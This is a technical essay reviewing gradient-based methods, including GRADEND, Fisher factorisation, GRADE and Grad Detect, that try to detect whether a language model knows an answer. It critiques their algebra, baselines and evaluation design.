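If a single gradient mixes a fact with its format and its type of answer, a large collection of gradients might separate them. GRADIEND does this for one chosen contrast. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used it to study German articles, where the right form of "the" depends on gender and case. For a swap such as "der" to "die", GRADIEND compresses a gradient g to a single number between −1 and 1,

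h = tanh(w · g + b),

and learns to turn h back into the difference between the gradients for the right article and the wrong one. The result is a direction in which to change the model's weights.

The models usually gave the right article such a high probability that its gradient was close to zero, which made training unstable. Drechsel and colleagues therefore computed the input gradient with the wrong article as the target. h then separated the two directions of the swap well, and its correlation with the intended label often exceeded 0.9 in the German models that fill in masked words. As with "Paris", though, h mostly reflects which target the experimenters chose.

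Updates for one combination of gender and case often changed articles in other combinations, and updates for different combinations affected many of the same neurons. Drechsel and colleagues see this as evidence that the models partly memorise articles instead of following a strict rule. The evidence is weak because, under either explanation, two updates that promote the same word would push the output in a similar direction and would affect other combinations wherever the inputs overlap.

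Per-example Fisher factorisation needs neither a chosen contrast nor a right answer. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, compute a separate Fisher matrix for each prompt, using the model's own distribution over answers, and scale the matrices to the same size. They then approximate all of them with a common set of directions hⱼ:

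F(xₙ) ≈ Σⱼ wₙⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ, with every wₙⱼ ≥ 0.

Each hⱼ is a direction in the space of weights, and wₙⱼ measures how strongly prompt n depends on it. A prompt can depend on several directions, whereas ordinary clustering would put it in a single group.

They applied this to a model with 360 million parameters and about 134,000 trivia questions. The top questions for one direction all asked what year someone died (Stalin, Franco, Shakespeare and Count Basie). Human raters saw a common theme in 90% of the groups of top questions they checked, compared with 1% of random groups. Moving the weights along a direction changed the model's predictions on that direction's top questions about 45 times as much as on random questions.

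The choice of target mattered here too. When Matena and Raffel replaced each Fisher matrix, which uses the whole answer distribution, with the gradient for the model's most likely answer, the share of groups whose top 16 questions had the same predicted answer rose from 27% to 86%. The themes in their examples correspond to types of question, much as some neurons correspond to a relation, and a theme such as "year of death" doesn't show whether the model knows when Stalin died. The true Fisher doesn't show this either, because it can't distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

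The method can, however, help find knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. The same model correctly classified 63.8% of film reviews as positive or negative. Matena and Raffel labelled each direction "positive" or "negative" if at least three-quarters of its top reviews had that true label, then classified every review by the directions it depended on. This raised accuracy to 88.7%, close to the 91.6% the model reached with six worked examples in its prompt. The information was evidently already in the model, although the researchers needed the true labels to interpret the directions.

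## Can the rank of a gradient show whether a model knows an answer?

Someone deciding whether to update a model may only need to know that it lacks an answer, even though a gradient can't reveal what that answer is. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to detect missing answers from the gradient's rank, the number of independent directions it contains. They treat a gradient as an estimate of the update a question requires, so they expect its rank to differ between questions the model can and can't answer. They cite elastic weight consolidation and FILA as inspiration, but their method, also called GRADE, computes no Fisher scores. GRADE predicts fairly well whether a model will answer correctly, but it is much less clear that it does so by measuring a required update.

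### From a question to a score

GRADE has two versions, which differ in their loss. The entropy version needs no answer. It runs the model on the question and takes the entropy of the prediction for the next token,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token. In the own-answer version, the model writes a response, and the loss is the usual −log p on the tokens of that response. For long reasoning, GRADE splits the response into steps at punctuation marks, computes a gradient for each step and averages the results.

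Either loss gives a gradient for the output matrix of the MLP in every layer. GRADE expresses this gradient in terms of the layer's inputs, measures how many directions it spreads over, and divides that number by the same measure for the inputs.

Ordinary rank is a poor measure here because it depends on which small values one counts as zero. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ gave a rank of 269 and a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ gave 299. GRADE therefore uses stable rank, which divides the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the largest one:

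stable rank = Σᵢ λᵢ/λ₁.

A matrix with eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of 2. The own-answer version squares the eigenvalues first, which would lower the result to about 1.4.

Each layer gives one ratio, so Llama 3.1 8B gives 32. A small neural network, the probe, turns these ratios into a probability that the model can answer the question. To train the probe, Wang and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times, or five for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. In most datasets, they labelled a question answerable if at least 80% of the answers were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were. They dropped the remaining questions, which made up 8% to 23% of each dataset. This makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

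### The ratio compares errors with activations

Let K be the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs kₜ, one for each token, and Δ the matrix whose rows are the errors δₜ. The prompt's gradient, Σₜ δₜkₜᵀ, is then G = ΔᵀK. GRADE finds the matrix A that writes the gradient as a combination of the inputs, G = AK:

A = GKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹.

If the inputs are linearly independent, substituting ΔᵀK for G gives

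A = ΔᵀKKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹ = Δᵀ.

GRADE then takes the stable rank of AᵀA, which is ΔΔᵀ. The entries of this matrix are the inner products δₜ·δₛ, so the inputs have dropped out of the numerator entirely. The score for a layer is

ratio = (stable rank of ΔΔᵀ) / (stable rank of KKᵀ).

It compares how widely the errors spread across tokens with how widely the activations do. Independence is plausible for ordinary questions, because an input in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 entries and most prompts have far fewer tokens than that. If some inputs are dependent, GRADE's pseudoinverse keeps only part of the errors. (The paper's appendix also gives a formula for long answers that uses the stable rank of the gradient itself, in which case the inputs would not drop out.)

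On a single prompt, K-FAC's input and error matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues as KKᵀ and ΔΔᵀ, apart from a constant factor. GRADE's ratio is therefore the stable rank of K-FAC's error matrix divided by that of its input matrix. The entropy version of GRADE resembles Fisher information only in form, because its errors are not gradients of an answer's log-probability.

The algebra doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of the ratio as a proxy for the proportion of required updates within the activated knowledge. Multiplying every error by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so it doesn't measure how large an update has to be. It also isn't a proportion, because it can exceed 1. If two tokens have almost parallel activations and perpendicular errors of equal length, the stable rank is about 1 for the activations and 2 for the errors, so the ratio is about 2.

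The rank of a gradient also needn't match the rank that an update requires. ROME installs each fact with a rank-one change, whether the fact is obscure or famous. The gradient has a higher rank mainly because errors at different tokens point in different directions.

In the last layer, the entropy version's ratio doesn't depend on the gradient. Only the question's final token has an error there, so ΔΔᵀ has a single non-zero entry and a stable rank of 1 for every question. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by the stable rank of the activations. In lower layers, attention passes errors back to earlier tokens, so the stable rank of ΔΔᵀ can vary.

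### Neither loss contains the right answer

If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 as the location of the Eiffel Tower, a training step that lowers the entropy makes "Rome" even more likely. The own-answer loss likewise reinforces whatever the model has just written, which it could already produce without an update. Neither update would teach the model that the tower is in Paris.

The size of the entropy gradient is also a poor match for missing knowledge. In the one-logit model it is

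p(1 − p)|z|, where z is the logit.

This is 0.045 when p = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 0.22 near p = 0.82. It then falls to zero at p = 0.50, where the model is completely undecided and might seem to need an update most. At p = 0.01 it is 0.045 again because entropy, like the true Fisher, is the same for a right answer and an equally confident wrong one. With a full vocabulary, the error at the logit of token i is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H), which is zero for every token when one token has all the probability or when all tokens are equally likely.

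Real predictions rarely reach either extreme. Stable rank also ignores the gradient's size, so a gradient close to zero can still have an ordinary stable rank. The entropy covers only the next token, so it may be high simply because the model could begin its answer with either "Paris" or "The".

Even when the targets are the right answers, rank seems to measure something other than missing knowledge. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank, another smooth count of directions, of gradients in the attention layers. They compared the 200 hardest and 200 easiest instructions in a training set, as rated by GPT-4o. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effective rank for the query matrices averaged 133 for the hard instructions and 20 for the easy ones, although the hard instructions had smaller gradients. Li and colleagues interpret a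 high rank as a sign of rich, high-quality training data. Length may also explain much of the difference, since a gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens.

### How well does GRADE predict correct answers?

Wang and colleagues tested GRADE on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B) and six datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask for single facts, while GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. The table gives Llama's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The strongest baseline was usually Align-P, a classifier trained on the model's hidden states from before it answers, but on MMLU and MATH the strongest was the total entropy of the response.

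| Dataset | Best baseline in the main comparison | GRADE, entropy version | GRADE, own-answer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| MATH | 0.704 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

The better of GRADE's two versions had a higher AUROC than every baseline in this comparison for all three models on all six datasets. The entropy version usually did best on questions about single facts, and the own-answer version on problems that need reasoning. Across both AUROC and accuracy, the own-answer version came first in 19 of 36 comparisons and the entropy version in 14, although the paper's text attributes the 19 to the entropy version.

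Align-P won the other three, with the highest accuracy on MMLU in every model (in Llama, 75.9% against 72.7%). Its AUROC on MMLU was only about 0.5, so it may mostly have predicted the more common label. Taken separately, each version of GRADE also lost some comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, the own-answer version had a lower AUROC than Align-P in both Llama and Qwen.

A further comparison on Llama tested self-consistency, which samples several answers and measures how well they agree. Its AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.830, closer to GRADE's 0.888 than Align-P's was. On HotpotQA, it scored higher than the entropy version, 0.825 to 0.810. The experiments used a single random seed, so a difference this small could be noise.

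### How much does the probe contribute?

When Wang and colleagues plotted the ratios layer by layer, they could not clearly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Setting a threshold on the average ratio, or on the ratio in the middle or last layer, worked consistently worse than the trained probe.

For a 32-layer model, the probe has about 52,000 weights, and it need not treat a high ratio as a sign of missing knowledge. It could learn that correct answers tend to occur with a high ratio in one layer and a low ratio in another. That would make it a useful predictor, but its predictions would not depend on interpreting each ratio as a required update.

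Dividing by the activations' stable rank also seems to matter only moderately. A probe trained on the gradient's rank alone did well, though the ratio did better in most settings. A more informative comparison would use a probe trained on the activations' stable rank alone, which in the last layer already determines the entropy version's ratio. If that probe did equally well, the backward pass would be unnecessary.

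In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) tested a gradient score that needs no training. They used the squared norm of the gradient of the answer's average token probability to measure what the model doesn't know. On TriviaQA, this score predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.52 across four models, which is close to chance. Asking the model to assess its own answer gave 0.69. Norm and stable rank measure different things, so this result doesn't show that a score based on stable rank would also fail without training.

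When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on uncertainty estimates from three models, it did no better than chance on the fourth. The relationship between gradient norm and correctness was sometimes reversed. GRADE tests its probes across datasets but not across models, so its experiments don't show whether the patterns it finds are specific to each network.

### Paraphrases, length and context

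The ratios are fairly stable when questions are reworded, whatever they measure. Wang and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions and kept only pairs where the answer was correct both times or wrong both times. Averaged over the six datasets, accuracy changed by 4.1% of its original value for the entropy version and 4.8% for the own-answer version, compared with 8.2% for Align-P. AUROC was less consistently stable. On HotpotQA, it changed by 8.3% for the entropy version and 5.9% for Align-P.

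They also trained probes on long inputs and tested them on short ones, and vice versa, then did the same for questions with and without a retrieved document. Across three datasets, GRADE was more accurate than Align-P in all 12 tests and had a higher AUROC in 10. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, when probes were trained on questions without documents and tested on questions with them. GRADE's AUROC was 0.842 and Align-P's was 0.673.

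These results support the original motivation for GRADE. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's hidden states, questions with a retrieved document had separated from those without one, but right and wrong answers had not separated. Such a plot shows only the most prominent differences, and a trained classifier can detect correctness from subtler ones. But Align-P's losses under transfer suggest it relied partly on features that change with the context.

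Dividing the gradient's stable rank by the rank of the hidden states reduces the influence of input length. On HotpotQA questions that Llama still got wrong with a retrieved document, the correlation with length was 0.59 for the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 for the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 for the ratio. The probe could still infer length from all the layers together, so the transfer tests are better evidence that it generalises.

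Another possible explanation for the stability under paraphrase is that the probe detects hard questions. A paraphrase keeps the topic the same, so a probe that has learned that Llama does badly on questions about minor politicians would make the same prediction for either wording.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well this kind of shortcut works. They gave the text of each question to a separate encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, then trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's internal states, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, including 0.70 on HotpotQA. Some topics were harder for Llama, and questions with only two possible answers were easier to guess.

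Removing these shortcuts also made probes that use the model's hidden states perform worse. On ParaRel, a set of factual statements, the AUROC of such a probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when Seo and colleagues tested it on subject areas absent from its training data. The AUROC of the question-only classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

GRADE's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.81 to 0.86 for a similar Llama model, so the relevant baseline on that dataset may be closer to 0.70 than to 0.50. This comparison is rough because the two studies labelled and filtered questions differently. GRADE also transferred between datasets, which is some evidence that it does not rely purely on a shortcut. The own-answer version transferred best, while the entropy version lost considerable accuracy even between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which contain similar kinds of questions.

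### Detection with an irrelevant target

A gradient can help predict correctness even when its target is unrelated to the answer. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) computed gradients for the fixed replies "Sure" and "Unfortunately". They averaged these gradients separately for questions the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. For a new question, they measured the cosine between its gradient and each average in every layer and gave the results to a small trained classifier.

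On TriviaQA, this distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 across 11 models, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's own confidence. Accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across 12 combinations of fixed reply and reference average. The signal was spread throughout the network, since the first five layers alone retained 96–97% of the full accuracy and the last five retained 98–99%.

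An update towards "Sure" doesn't add the fact that a question asks for, so Kamat and colleagues must be detecting something else, possibly something in the activations. For a single token, the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between their errors multiplied by the cosine between their inputs. If every question has the same target, the errors may be similar too, and the cosine between gradients then mostly compares the inputs. Kamat and colleagues' method did beat a probe of the last layer's hidden states, but the gradients covered every layer.

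Katz and colleagues found that only one of their gradient results depended on whether the model answered correctly, and they attributed that dependence to the wrong answers being mostly function words such as "the". A trained classifier could still find subtler differences, but this finding is another reason to check what the classifier uses.

### Wrong answers without missing knowledge

Wang and colleagues define a knowledge gap by whether the model answers correctly, which is only a rough guide to what it knows. A model that always picks the same option will be consistently right on about a quarter of four-option questions, so those questions would count as answerable. A model can also get a question wrong because it recalls a strong but misleading association.

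In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this standard.

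Probes of hidden states distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for association-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The two kinds of error may also call for different updates, since a model that says "Chicago" has to learn which relation connects the city to Obama.

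GRADE's test on confidently wrong answers comes closest to this case. Wang and colleagues collected 500 questions on which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE labelled 72.6% of them unanswerable, compared with 67.5% for Align-P and 32.8% for response entropy. Self-consistency labelled none of them unanswerable, because it relies on differences between answers.

The test has no matching set of confident right answers. A detector that called every question unanswerable would score 100%, so GRADE's lead of about 26 questions over Align-P could come from predicting "unanswerable" more readily. A balanced test would report how often each detector also rejects equally confident right answers, separately for association-driven and other errors.

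GRADE's explanations of individual answers have a similar limitation. To score a token, Wang and colleagues add up its row in the projected matrix, which under the same algebra gives

δₜ · Σₛ δₛ.

This score measures how closely the token's error aligns with the total error. In one correct solution to a GSM8K problem, high scores clustered on words such as "multiply" and the number that followed. In an incorrect solution, they began around a unit conversion and spread through the rest of the answer. The pattern may help a reader find uncertain steps, but it doesn't show which word should have been different, because the target is the model's own response.

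### How to test for a required update

The most direct test would compare GRADE's predictions for the same question before and after the model learns the answer. Researchers could teach a model half of a set of invented facts and keep the other half, matched in format, length and topic, as controls. If GRADE detects missing knowledge, its predictions should change from "unanswerable" to "answerable" for the learned facts and stay the same for the controls. A shortcut based on the wording of the question couldn't produce this difference.

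Passing that test would show that the ratios depend on whether the model knows an answer, but not that they measure how much the model must change to learn a fact. To measure that, a fact's ratio before training would have to predict how training changes the weights. Researchers could teach the model each fact separately and record the size and stable rank of the resulting weight change. The ratio should predict at least one of these better than the initial loss on the right answer, the length of the prompt and the activations' stable rank do.
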